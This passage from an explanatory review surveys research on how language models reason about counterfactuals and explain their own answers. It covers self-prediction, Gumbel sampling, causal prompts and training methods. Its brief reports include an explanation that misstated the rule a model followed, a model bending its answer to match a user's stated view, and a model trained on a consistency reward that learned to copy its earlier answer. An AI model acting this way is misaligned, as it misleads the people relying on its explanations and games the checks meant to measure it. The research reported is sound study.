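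Some explanations were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example). The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was available to an outsider who knew only the question and the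 answer.

### Training a model to reveal what would change its answer

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turned this kind of test into a training method. Some of the changed questions remove a cue from the original prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Others are related questions written by a language model, for instance by replacing "most" with "least".

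Another language model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain of thought, the answer and the changed question, then predicts the answer to the changed question. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. The simulator also makes a prediction without seeing the chain of thought, and comparing the two predictions determines how much weight the example gets in training. When a chain of thought fails, the model rewrites it up to ten times. Training makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. It penalizes reasoning that hides a cue's influence, but doesn't penalize following the cue.

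In one prompt, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still answered no, but a reader could now tell that it would have answered yes if the user had not given an opinion.

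The gains with cues were large. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87% after. After training, it wrongly reported a change in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A combined measure of both kinds of error improved by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. With model-written questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, even that gain came from answers becoming more predictable, not from more informative reasoning.

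The difference makes sense, because one sentence about the cue is enough to determine the prediction, whereas a model-written question can be about almost anything related to the original. The low rate of false alarms shows that the model had not simply learned to attribute its answer to the cue every time. But training with one kind of changed question did not help with the other. Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the combined measure rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

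### The smallest change that flips an answer

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models themselves, rather than an outside predictor, to name a change that would flip their answer. In one task, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Only 1,600 combinations were possible, so the researchers collected the model's answer to every one and calculated the smallest change that would flip each answer. They did the same for questions about income and heart disease.

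When the seven models were free to choose any change, they nearly always found one that changed their answer, but on average it was the smallest such change only 2.9% of the time. To make a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. This is like telling a rejected loan applicant that an extra million dollars of income would have secured the loan.

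When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest working change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. The reasoning models could tell almost perfectly which of several cases was closest to the original. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question, so unstable answers were not the main problem.

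More likely, the models did not try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so in 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1, which often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of changes that worked only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

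These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study tests what a model can do by thinking alone. A model with access to a copy of itself could find the smallest change by trial and error, without any self-knowledge.

Larger models do better on a looser version of the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models by having them edit film reviews and short arguments to flip their own verdicts. Each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion weights, while *An Empirical Study* included models with about 1 billion. When a model in *An Empirical Study* first had to identify the words behind its verdict, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked. This made them look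 like better explanations, but they were worse predictions because they flipped the verdict less often.

### Replaying the random choices

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. If the sampler picks at random, changing the prompt and running the model again does not quite answer the counterfactual question, because any difference between the two runs may come from the new prompt or from different random numbers. To find out what the model would have written in the original run if the prompt had been different, one has to use the same random numbers in both runs.

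*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking each token exactly equals its probability. The random numbers are the background factors, and the sampler can reuse them with a different prompt.

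Suppose a model is completing the sentence "On a cold morning she drank", and only three tokens are possible. We then change "cold" to "hot":

| | tea | coffee | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, cold morning | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logarithm of probability | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random number | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| **Total, cold morning** | −0.59 | **0.00** | −1.21 |
| Probability, hot morning | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
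| Logarithm of probability | −1.61 | −1.20 | −0.69 |
| Same random number | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| **Total, hot morning** | −1.51 | **0.00** | −0.29 |

The model wrote "coffee". With the same random numbers, it would also have written "coffee" if the morning had been hot, even though "water" would then have been the most probable word.

If nobody recorded the random numbers, they can still be partly inferred from the fact that "coffee" won. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a procedure for this abduction step. It draws a total for the winning token and lower totals for all the others, then subtracts each token's log probability to recover a possible set of random numbers. In the example, the random number for "water" might have been 0.90. "Coffee" would still have won on the cold morning, but "water" would have won on the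 hot one, with a total of 0.21. Across all the random numbers consistent with the original answer, the counterfactual answer is "coffee" about 77% of the time and "water" about 23%. A fresh run on the hot morning would give "tea" 20% of the time, "coffee" 30% and "water" 50%.

A property called *counterfactual stability* rules out "tea". *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that another option can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. The probability of "coffee" stayed the same and that of "tea" fell, so "tea" cannot replace "coffee".

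These figures depend on how the sampler works. Another sampler could draw a single number between 0 and 1 and, on the cold morning, pick "tea" below 0.5, "coffee" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "water" above that. On the hot morning, it would pick "tea" below 0.2, "coffee" from 0.2 to 0.5 and "water" above that. If it picked "coffee" on the cold morning, the number was between 0.5 and 0.8, so the hot-morning answer would certainly have been "water". Both samplers produce the same probabilities for both prompts but imply different results for this particular case, as with the inert and the double-edged drug. Chatzi and colleagues avoid the problem by building the sampler themselves. When a text comes from an unknown sampler, the Gumbel method is an assumption, which Ravfogel and colleagues defend mainly by its long use in research on human choices.

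Reusing the same random numbers when a model generates text again can separate the effect of a change from chance. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who seeks a legendary island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the random numbers the same, the story began identically but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love, so the name itself made a difference. In another test, the model invented people for a census. The median incomes of its men and women were equal, but when the researchers changed individual men to women, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell. When they changed women to men, most incomes stayed the same or rose.

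Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of editing a model. After an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, GPT-2 XL still put the museum in Paris in 45.4% of the counterfactual sentences. The edit also changed other details, such as replacing the museum's founder with a pope. More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) used recovered random numbers to produce alternative versions of student writing that stay close to the original.

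### From tokens to meanings

The same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent, a model that acts by choosing from a numbered list, meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Keeping the random numbers for each token makes "2" more likely again, so the agent's cautious choice to hide from the bear is treated as evidence that it would recklessly face the lion.

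Their alternative is to classify each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous. The method infers the background factors behind the observed meaning, predicts the meaning in the new situation, and favours actions that fit it. In the jungle, the agent would probably run or hide, however those options are numbered.

Pona and colleagues tested this on short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after an intervention that shifted the model from writing about men to writing about women. The most probable profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method, but in only 4% with the new method, using professions as the meanings. On Reddit comments with one word of the prompt changed, the most probable emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token method and 2% with the new one.

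But fewer changes are not necessarily better. If GPT-2 XL gives women different professions, a method that preserves the profession hides the bias Chatzi and colleagues were looking for. The token method is right for finding out what a particular program would have printed. The meaning-based method suits questions about how an agent with the same tendencies would have behaved, but someone first has to decide which tendencies matter.

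### What self-prediction shows about other counterfactuals

A model that reliably predicts its own answers to changed prompts has accurate information about its own behaviour, or can work it out. Such predictions help people decide whether to rely on the model. A hospital, for instance, would want to know whether a model's diagnosis depends on the patient's age. But a prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A model that answers as if music clears the sky could correctly predict that it would forecast clear skies for Professor Vance, but its answer about the comet would still be wrong.

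Self-prediction also requires much less abduction than most questions about the past. The prompt is known, the weights do not change between runs, and a computer can record the random numbers. When researchers replay those numbers, the sampling software reproduces the random choices, so the result doesn't measure the model's ability to reason about counterfactuals. Nobody has a comparable record of the patient's heart or the strain of bacterium. A model might correctly identify which detail in the notes would have led it to recommend drug B and still be unable to predict whether drug B would have saved her.

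## Experiments with prompts

How well a model answers a counterfactual question depends partly on the prompt. Models answered questions about real policies better when they wrote out their reasoning, and simulated shoppers were more realistic when the prompt described the experiment. Other researchers have written prompts that guide a model through the steps of a causal analysis or make it check its own answer.

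### Writing out the causal structure

Jin and colleagues published a prompt called CausalCoT together with their CLadder benchmark. It breaks a causal question into six steps:

1. List which events directly affect which others (the causal graph).
2. Identify the type of question, such as interventional or counterfactual.
3. Write the question in formal notation.
4. Collect the relevant facts and probabilities.
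5. Derive a formula for the answer.
6. Calculate the answer.

Chen and colleagues tried the CausalCoT prompt on CounterBench, where it raised accuracy by more than 20 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but did not help GPT-3.5. It made almost no difference in a test on CLadder's counterfactual questions, where Gemini 1.5 models scored 64.8% with the prompt and 64.2% without it.

CausalCoT produced the wrong solution to the question about Nuv and Wrox, dropping the "not" between Druk and Plog. Its causal graph represents their link only as "Druk → Plog", which shows that Druk affects Plog but not how.

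Chen and colleagues designed their own prompt, CoIn, to reduce mistakes in working out consequences. They describe five phases:

1. **Extraction.** Write down the causal graph and the stated facts.
2. **Abduction.** Infer hidden conditions from the observed facts.
3. **Intervention.** Replace the rule for the changed event with its new value.
4. **Forward inference.** Find an event whose causes all have known values, work out whether it happens, and repeat until the outcome is clear.
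5. **Backtracking.** Recalculate each event from its causes and look for contradictions. (This has nothing to do with backtracking counterfactuals.)

Accuracy on CounterBench rose for all of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Plain question | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
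| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

CoIn also reached 79.0% on the CLadder questions.

The gains are large, but they probably don't come from all five phases. The published prompt tells the model to collect only the values stated in the question and not to infer others from the rules, which leaves little room for abduction. In the published CoIn solution to the Nuv question, the model doesn't go back to check anything either. It gets the answer right because the prompt has it write a rule for each event next to the graph, including "NOT" for Plog.

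CoIn's prompt also contains worked examples, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the instructions. The examples may mainly teach the format. In one of them, pexu causes kraz, and only pexu without kraz causes hwax, so hwax could never happen, yet in the example it does.

The remaining errors are consistent with this interpretation. GPT-4o scored 100% on basic questions but 76.5% on backdoor questions, where the model has to infer that a common cause occurred. In a sample of 50 answers, mistakes in working out consequences fell from 86% of errors with CausalCoT to 46% with CoIn, while misread causal relations rose from 12% to 50%. At GPT-4o's overall error rates, misreadings would have risen from about 3 to about 5 per 100 questions. The sample is small, but writing out every rule may give the model more chances to get one wrong.

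### Double counterfactual consistency

CausalCoT and CoIn guide a model towards an answer but cannot tell whether it is right. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that works without an answer key, which they call *double counterfactual consistency*:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It makes up a change to the question and answers the changed version.
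3. It makes up a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.
4. A program compares the first and third answers. If they match, the model counts as consistent.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 calculated that the shop sold 10 smart TVs and 5 analog ones, so 25 were OLED. It then worked through a case in which a promotion had sold 5 more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which leaves 40 − 15 − 5 = 20 OLED sets. Finally, it removed the promotion and got 25 again. The first and third answers match, so Phi-4 passed.

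The model is normally given a few worked examples and then does all of this in one response. If the answers disagree, the program discards the response and the model generates another. Reaching agreement took an average of 3.97 attempts across all the experiments.

#### What the check improved

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models, two each from the Llama 3, Phi and Qwen3 families. They measured consistency on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and CruxEval (short Python functions). To see whether the check also made answers more accurate, they used the original and altered versions of GSM8K and CruxEval. Some altered GSM8K problems contain irrelevant information, and others have an extra condition. In one of the latter, Randolph reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the answer is 0.

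Lin and colleagues compared the method with a plain question and with worked examples alone, and reported the results in charts without exact figures. On the altered GSM8K problems, repeating the procedure until the answers agreed made most models substantially more accurate than either alternative did. On the original GSM8K, it was little or no better than worked examples alone. They suspect that models have memorised much of GSM8K and gain little from careful reasoning on it. On the altered CruxEval, the Llama models improved but the others got worse.

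The Qwen models were also an exception on problems with irrelevant information. The worked examples lowered their accuracy more than the check raised it. When Lin and colleagues removed the examples and kept only the instructions, the Qwen models did better than with any other prompt.

The comparison favours the new method because it gets about 12 answers per question, from four attempts with three answers each, while the alternatives got only one. A model can often improve by answering the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Lin and colleagues mention this technique but do not use it as a baseline, so some of the gains could come from repetition rather than the counterfactual steps.

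#### How a wrong answer can pass

The check never looks at the second answer, which is the counterfactual one. Several kinds of faulty reasoning about the televisions would therefore pass:

| What the model does | First answer | With promotion | Promotion cancelled | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 25 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Ignores both changes | 25 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Adds 5 instead of subtracting, then copies its first answer | 25 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
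| Forgets the analog TVs every time | 30 | 25 | 30 | Yes |
| Forgets to cancel the promotion | 25 | 20 | 20 | No |

Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second being right. In the television problem it does not, because the 20 is not used to calculate the final 25.

The check can also reject a correct answer. In another problem, Qwen3 8B correctly calculated that a woman who used an ounce of sunscreen an hour needed four 8-ounce bottles for her holiday. It then changed the problem so that she applied the sunscreen every two hours, and got two bottles. To undo the change, it returned to hourly use but also doubled the size of the bottles, so it got two again. Because this didn't match the original answer of four, the program would have discarded that answer.

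#### Consistency as a training reward

Lin and colleagues also used consistency as a reward in reinforcement learning. The program checks only whether the first and third answers match, so two matching wrong answers earn the same reward as two right ones. On the altered GSM8K problems, this training raised accuracy slightly more than repeated attempts did.

But a model can learn to earn the reward by copying. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B for longer than usual and then gave it the problem about Randolph, who is 55 and five years older than Sydney. The right answer is 0, but the model answered 55. In the third step, it reasoned that Randolph should give a random number but then wrote 55 again. The researchers recommend stopping the training before models start to do this.

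As a stronger remedy, Lin and colleagues also suggest running the three steps as separate calls to the model, each given only the previous step's answer. The model then writes its third answer without access to the first. They would use this version only when necessary, because it takes more computation and complicates training.

Separate calls prevent direct copying, but a model that ignores both changes would still answer 25 three times. The check is even weaker for a question about a past case, because undoing the change restores the factual case, whose outcome is already in the prompt. With the program that returned −6 when x was 10, a model asked about x = 10, then x = 20, then x = 10 again can copy −6 from the prompt for its first and last answers. Only the answer for x = 20 requires abduction, and the check doesn't test whether that answer is correct.

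### Finding the step that caused a failure

When several AI agents work on a task together and fail, their developers want to know where things went wrong. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, turn this into a counterfactual question: which single changed step would have led to success? Their prompt, A2P, takes its three parts from Pearl's procedure:

- **Abduct.** Infer the hidden reason for a suspect step, such as a mistaken assumption.
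- **Act.** State exactly what the agent should have done instead.
- **Predict.** Imagine the next three to five turns and judge whether the team would have succeeded.

The model considers each suspect step in this way and identifies the earliest one whose correction it predicts would have made the task succeed. It does this without rerunning the task, so the prediction is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

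Weng and colleagues tested A2P with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents. A2P identified the step that caused the failure in 47.46% of these runs, compared with 16.67% for a plain prompt and 19.06% for random guessing. In the other 58 runs, people had designed the team. A2P scored 29.31% on these, compared with 12.07% for a plain prompt and 4.16% for random guessing.

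#### How much the causal steps contribute

A2P also numbers every step in the log, which has nothing to do with causal reasoning. ResearAI's *A2P*, the published code, lists this numbering as one of the method's components. On the teams assembled by an algorithm, it made the largest difference:

| Prompt | Right step identified |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 16.67% |
| A2P without step numbers | 17.78% |
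| A2P without "Predict" | 40.32% |
| A2P without "Abduct" | 41.11% |
| Full A2P | 47.46% |

Without numbered steps, A2P was only about one point better than the plain prompt. With them, "Abduct" and "Predict" each seem to add 6 or 7 points. The study did not test a plain prompt with numbered steps, which would show how much of the gain comes from numbering alone.

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the same group from 20.63% to 48.41% just by grouping consecutive steps taken by the same agent. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 46.40% with the ungrouped log and a plain prompt. Opus 5 also achieved the best result they report, 55.20%, by first building a graph of how earlier outputs influenced later steps, then moving through the graph and checking it against the log.

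Weng and colleagues' own figures also vary. They tried adding formal criteria for a root cause, but left them out of the final prompt because the criteria made no significant difference. The version without the criteria should be the final prompt, but in that comparison it averaged only 43.81% on the first group and 23.10% on the second. An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work on the paper, including the analysis and writing, and the human authors advise readers to evaluate the findings critically.

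#### How the benchmark identifies the right step

The labels in Who&When identify a run's *decisive error*, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs, and the tasks were not rerun with the mistake corrected to test this counterfactual. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels and settled them through discussion. A2P's score on Who&When therefore measures how often the model agrees with people's judgements about what would have happened.

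To test labels that identify the step where a coding agent went wrong, annotators for *TrajAudit* (2026) replaced the labelled step with a corrected one and left the earlier steps unchanged. If the agent then succeeds, the label becomes more believable, although other corrections might have worked too. One successful rerun is weak evidence when the agent chooses partly at random, because it might have succeeded on a second try without any correction.

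Some failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 11.1% had a confirmed step that made the goal impossible to reach. In most of the others, the agent gave up. Requiring a step to make the goal impossible is a stricter standard than Zhang and colleagues', since an agent that gives up too early might still have succeeded if it had continued.

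Labels can also follow a pattern that a model could exploit. When most agents fail by giving up, the labelled step is usually the last. Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs from the same customer-service benchmark. On the Who&When teams assembled by an algorithm, the best rule of this kind is to always pick the first step, which is right only 15.9% of the time, so position alone cannot explain A2P's score there.

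### A worked prompt

The following prompt draws on these experiments and on the errors that researchers have found in models' answers. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Suppose the story is that Lena drives to the station, which usually takes 30 minutes. On Tuesday it was raining and she set off late, at 8:20, as she often does on wet days. She arrived at 9:10 and missed the 8:45 train, which had left on time. Would she have caught it if she had set off at 8:10?

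| Line of the prompt | A good answer | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| List what happened, including the outcome. | It rained. Lena left at 8:20 and arrived at 9:10. The train left at 8:45, and she missed it. | Making up facts or contradicting the text |
| Infer what hidden circumstances could explain the outcome. Give more than one if several fit. | The drive took 50 minutes, 20 more than usual. Heavy traffic or an accident may have slowed her down. | Ignoring the particular case and predicting a typical one |
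| List what the changed condition could affect, directly or indirectly. | Her time of arrival, the traffic she meets, and whether she catches the train. | Leaving a downstream event unchanged |
| List what it could not affect, and keep those things the same. | The rain, the 8:45 departure, and any accident that did not involve her. | Changing events that are not downstream, as when music clears the sky in CoBe |
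| Change only the stated condition. Do not alter its causes to explain it. | Lena leaves at 8:10, even though it is still a wet day. | Backtracking |
| Work forward one event at a time, and write down the rule you use at each step. | If the drive still takes 50 minutes, she arrives at 9:00, 15 minutes after the train has left. | Losing track of a rule, such as the "not" in the Nuv question |
| State the new outcome, how certain it is, and what could change it. | She would probably still have missed the train. She would have caught it only if the drive had taken 35 minutes or less, for instance because she passed the site of an accident before it happened. | Giving one answer with confidence when several hidden circumstances fit |

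The second line matters most. A model that ignored Tuesday's drive and used the normal 30 minutes would predict that Lena arrives at 8:40, in time for the train. A model that treated the question as associational could make the same mistake by inferring a dry day from the early start, and clear roads from the dry day.

A detailed prompt can also hinder a model that already reasons at length. In the sunscreen problem, Qwen3 8B followed the format of the worked examples and failed to undo its change. Without the examples, it reviewed its reasoning and corrected a similar mistake. For such a model, these seven lines could work less well than the plain question.

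## Experiments with training

Further training changes a model's weights, so unlike a prompt, it affects all the model's later answers. It is hard to show that the model has learned to do more than answer the kind of question it was trained on. In the training experiments described so far, models learned to reveal which cues had influenced them, but one rewarded for consistency began to copy its own answers, and fine-tuning on false premises may have damaged stored facts.

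### Scoring two answers together

In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini model on puzzles about a party. Anna needs at least 4 candies to be happy, and Bill needs at least 6. Dave needs at least 10, or fewer if Anna and Bill are both happy. The prompt lists how many candies each guest gets. The model then answers whether Dave is happy (a factual question) and whether he would be happy if Anna's mood were reversed (a counterfactual one).

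Together, the two answers show how Anna's mood is related to Dave's:

- Her happiness was **necessary** for his if both are happy and he would not have been happy without it. This is the case if Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 3. If Dave gets 11, he would be happy anyway, so hers was not necessary.
- Her happiness would have been **sufficient** for his if neither is happy but he would have been happy if she had been. This is the case if Anna gets 2 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 3.

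Two similar categories cover the cases in which only one of them is happy. For each relation, the *inconsistency rate* is how often the model's two answers imply the wrong conclusion.

Ordinary accuracy can hide such mistakes. Suppose that, among parties where Anna and Dave are both happy, a model gets 20% of factual answers and 20% of counterfactual answers wrong. It identifies the relation correctly 80% of the time if both kinds of mistake occur on the same parties, but only 60% of the time if they occur on different parties.

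Hüyük and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to both questions. The second, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), compared two of the model's answers to the same question and made the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. The third, *causal consistency feedback*, also used DPO, but the model answered both questions in one conversation, and training favoured the pair of answers that got more of the relations right.

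On the party puzzle, training on only one type of question reduced errors on that type but did not improve the inconsistency rate for sufficiency. Causal consistency feedback substantially reduced both types of error and the inconsistency rate.

#### Transfer to other links

The researchers also tested whether training on some causal links helped with others. They used the puzzle and three more realistic problems: choosing a breast cancer treatment, identifying faults in power lines, and a school mathematics question. The table gives the average inconsistency rates on the realistic problems, where 1 is the rate before training and lower is better:

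| Links in training | Link in the test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | A → B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| A → B and B → C | A → C | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| A → C and A → B | B → C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| A → C and B → C | A → B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| One cause of an effect | Another cause of the same effect | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| One effect of a cause | Another effect of the same cause | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |

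After training on both parts of a chain, models were inconsistent about half as often on the whole chain. But when tested on a new effect of a familiar cause, they did worse than before training under all three methods. Consistency feedback had the lowest inconsistency rate in only two of the six rows, so its advantage on the party puzzle did not clearly carry over.

Some of the improvement comes from better factual answers. When the test changes the cause but keeps the effect, the factual question stays the same. In this case, fine-tuning on factual questions alone reduced the inconsistency rate to 0.49, close to the 0.42 achieved with both factual and counterfactual questions. The models trained on both types had also seen twice as many examples in these three problems.

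All this transfer happens within a single system, such as one party with one set of rules, and every cause and effect has only two possible values. The prompt also states how many candies everyone got. As in most CounterBench questions, the model has to trace effects but does not have to infer any background factor.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on programs

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 5,500 questions that require abduction. The questions were about short programs with if-else branches and a hidden value.

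One group of models learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The stronger model tried each question up to eight times, stopping when it reached the right answer. The finished set had an exact-match score of 88.9%, so about a ninth of its solutions had wrong or incomplete answers.

The other group learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model made 24 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded those that listed every valid answer and no invalid ones. Training then made attempts that scored above the average of the 24 more likely.

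The exact-match scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Training | Short branches (familiar) | Long nested branches | Three hidden values | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| | Imitation | 44.4 | 32.0 | 20.7 | 2.4 |
| | Reinforcement | 20.2 | 39.6 | 25.2 | 4.2 |
| 3B | None | 11.8 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| | Imitation | 53.2 | 34.7 | 21.6 | 2.2 |
| | Reinforcement | 55.2 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
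| 7B | None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| | Imitation | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| | Reinforcement | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on every kind of unfamiliar program, at every model size. On familiar programs, the smallest model did much better with imitation. This may be because it rarely found the right answer at first, which left few successes to reinforce.

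Vashishtha and colleagues write that imitation failed on problems with an unfamiliar structure, but their results are mixed. On programs with three hidden values, imitation improved all three models, raising the 7B model from 17.9% to 23.3%. On loops, it lowered the 7B model's exact match slightly, from 3.3% to 2.1%. The model's F1 score, which gives partial credit, fell further, from 7.3% to 2.5%.

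Reinforcement learning also had limited success on loops. The 7B model's score more than doubled, but only to about 8%, compared with 63.1% for the model that had written the solutions used for imitation.

When o4-mini graded the written reasoning, the models trained by reinforcement learning had the highest planning scores on every kind of program. Their execution scores fell sharply on loops and on programs with three hidden values. This suggests that these models tried to infer the hidden values but made mistakes in the calculations. However, the planning score favours solutions that set up an equation.

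#### From programs to word problems

The researchers then gave the models word problems like the one about Ravi's catering trays, in which the fee for each tray is missing. Before training, the three models solved 9.0%, 22.0% and 39.0% of these problems, in order of size. Reinforcement learning on code raised all three scores, with larger gains for larger models. Imitation did not help at any size.

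This is the study's best evidence that training taught a general method, since the models had practised only on programs. But the problems are simpler than most questions about the past, because the missing fee is mentioned and how it enters the total is clear. Better arithmetic could also explain part of the gain, as the untrained 7B model solved only 60.4% of the problems even when given the fee. Testing the trained models under the same condition would show how much of the improvement came from abduction.

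### Programs that grow one variable at a time

Astorga and colleagues built much larger causal systems for training in CauSim. GPT-5 first writes a program with one variable and one background factor. It then adds variables one at a time until there are ten, choosing each new variable's causes and effects from the existing ones. At each stage, another program rejects any version that crashes or contains a causal loop. The variables have meaningless four-letter names so that stored knowledge doesn't help.

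The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on systems of two, four, six and then eight variables. At each size, the model answered interventional and counterfactual questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions before moving to the next size. This worked better than training on the same number of questions from only the smallest systems or only the largest.

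An answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every variable. Where several outcomes were possible, it needed to give only one of them. The scores on counterfactual questions were:

| Test programs | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | 13.9% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Medical subjects | 17.9% | 31.3% | 60.4% |

The trained model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on programs like those it had trained on, but scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on medical ones. This comparison is rough because the researchers did not control for differences in how the models ran. Training also worked for Llama 3.2 3B, so the gains are not specific to Qwen models. A 7B Qwen model trained on programs it had written itself improved about as much as one trained on programs written by GPT-5.

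After training, the model did better on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones with meaningless names (43.5% against 34.9%), although counterfactual questions require an extra step. This is possibly because the factual case gives the values of variables that the change does not affect, so the model can copy them. Counterfactual questions are also easier because any one of several valid outcomes is accepted.

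#### Does the skill transfer to prose?

To find out, the researchers turned the medical programs into English descriptions. Averaged over systems of one to ten variables, the model's scores on counterfactual questions were:

- 10% before training;
- 21% after training on descriptions of systems with meaningless names;
- 33% after training on the code for such systems;
- 38% after training on the code and then on the descriptions.

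Training on code therefore helped with English descriptions more than training on descriptions did. The model trained on both also had more training in total, so its extra five points may not come from combining the two.

But these descriptions are very different from ordinary stories. A typical one gives the rule that someone's immune status is "naive" if their vaccination history is "none", "primed" if it is "partial", and "boosted" otherwise. The text states every causal rule, as the code does. So the experiment shows transfer to another way of writing the equations, but not to stories like the one about the surgeon and the broken femur, where the reader has to supply them.

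The gains were smaller on systems from other sources. On mathematics problems that the researchers converted into programs, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 23.1% to 36.4%. On three standard networks of probabilities, including one about cancer, it rose from 2–7% to 8–19%. The researchers also report an improvement on mathematics problems in English that left some rules unspecified.

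These results complicate the comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning, because CauSim also uses supervised fine-tuning, yet what its model learned carried over from code to English. The important difference may be that CauSim's model learned from its own correct solutions, while the models of Vashishtha and colleagues imitated another model's. The two studies used different tasks, so only a direct comparison could settle this.

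### Predicting only the difference

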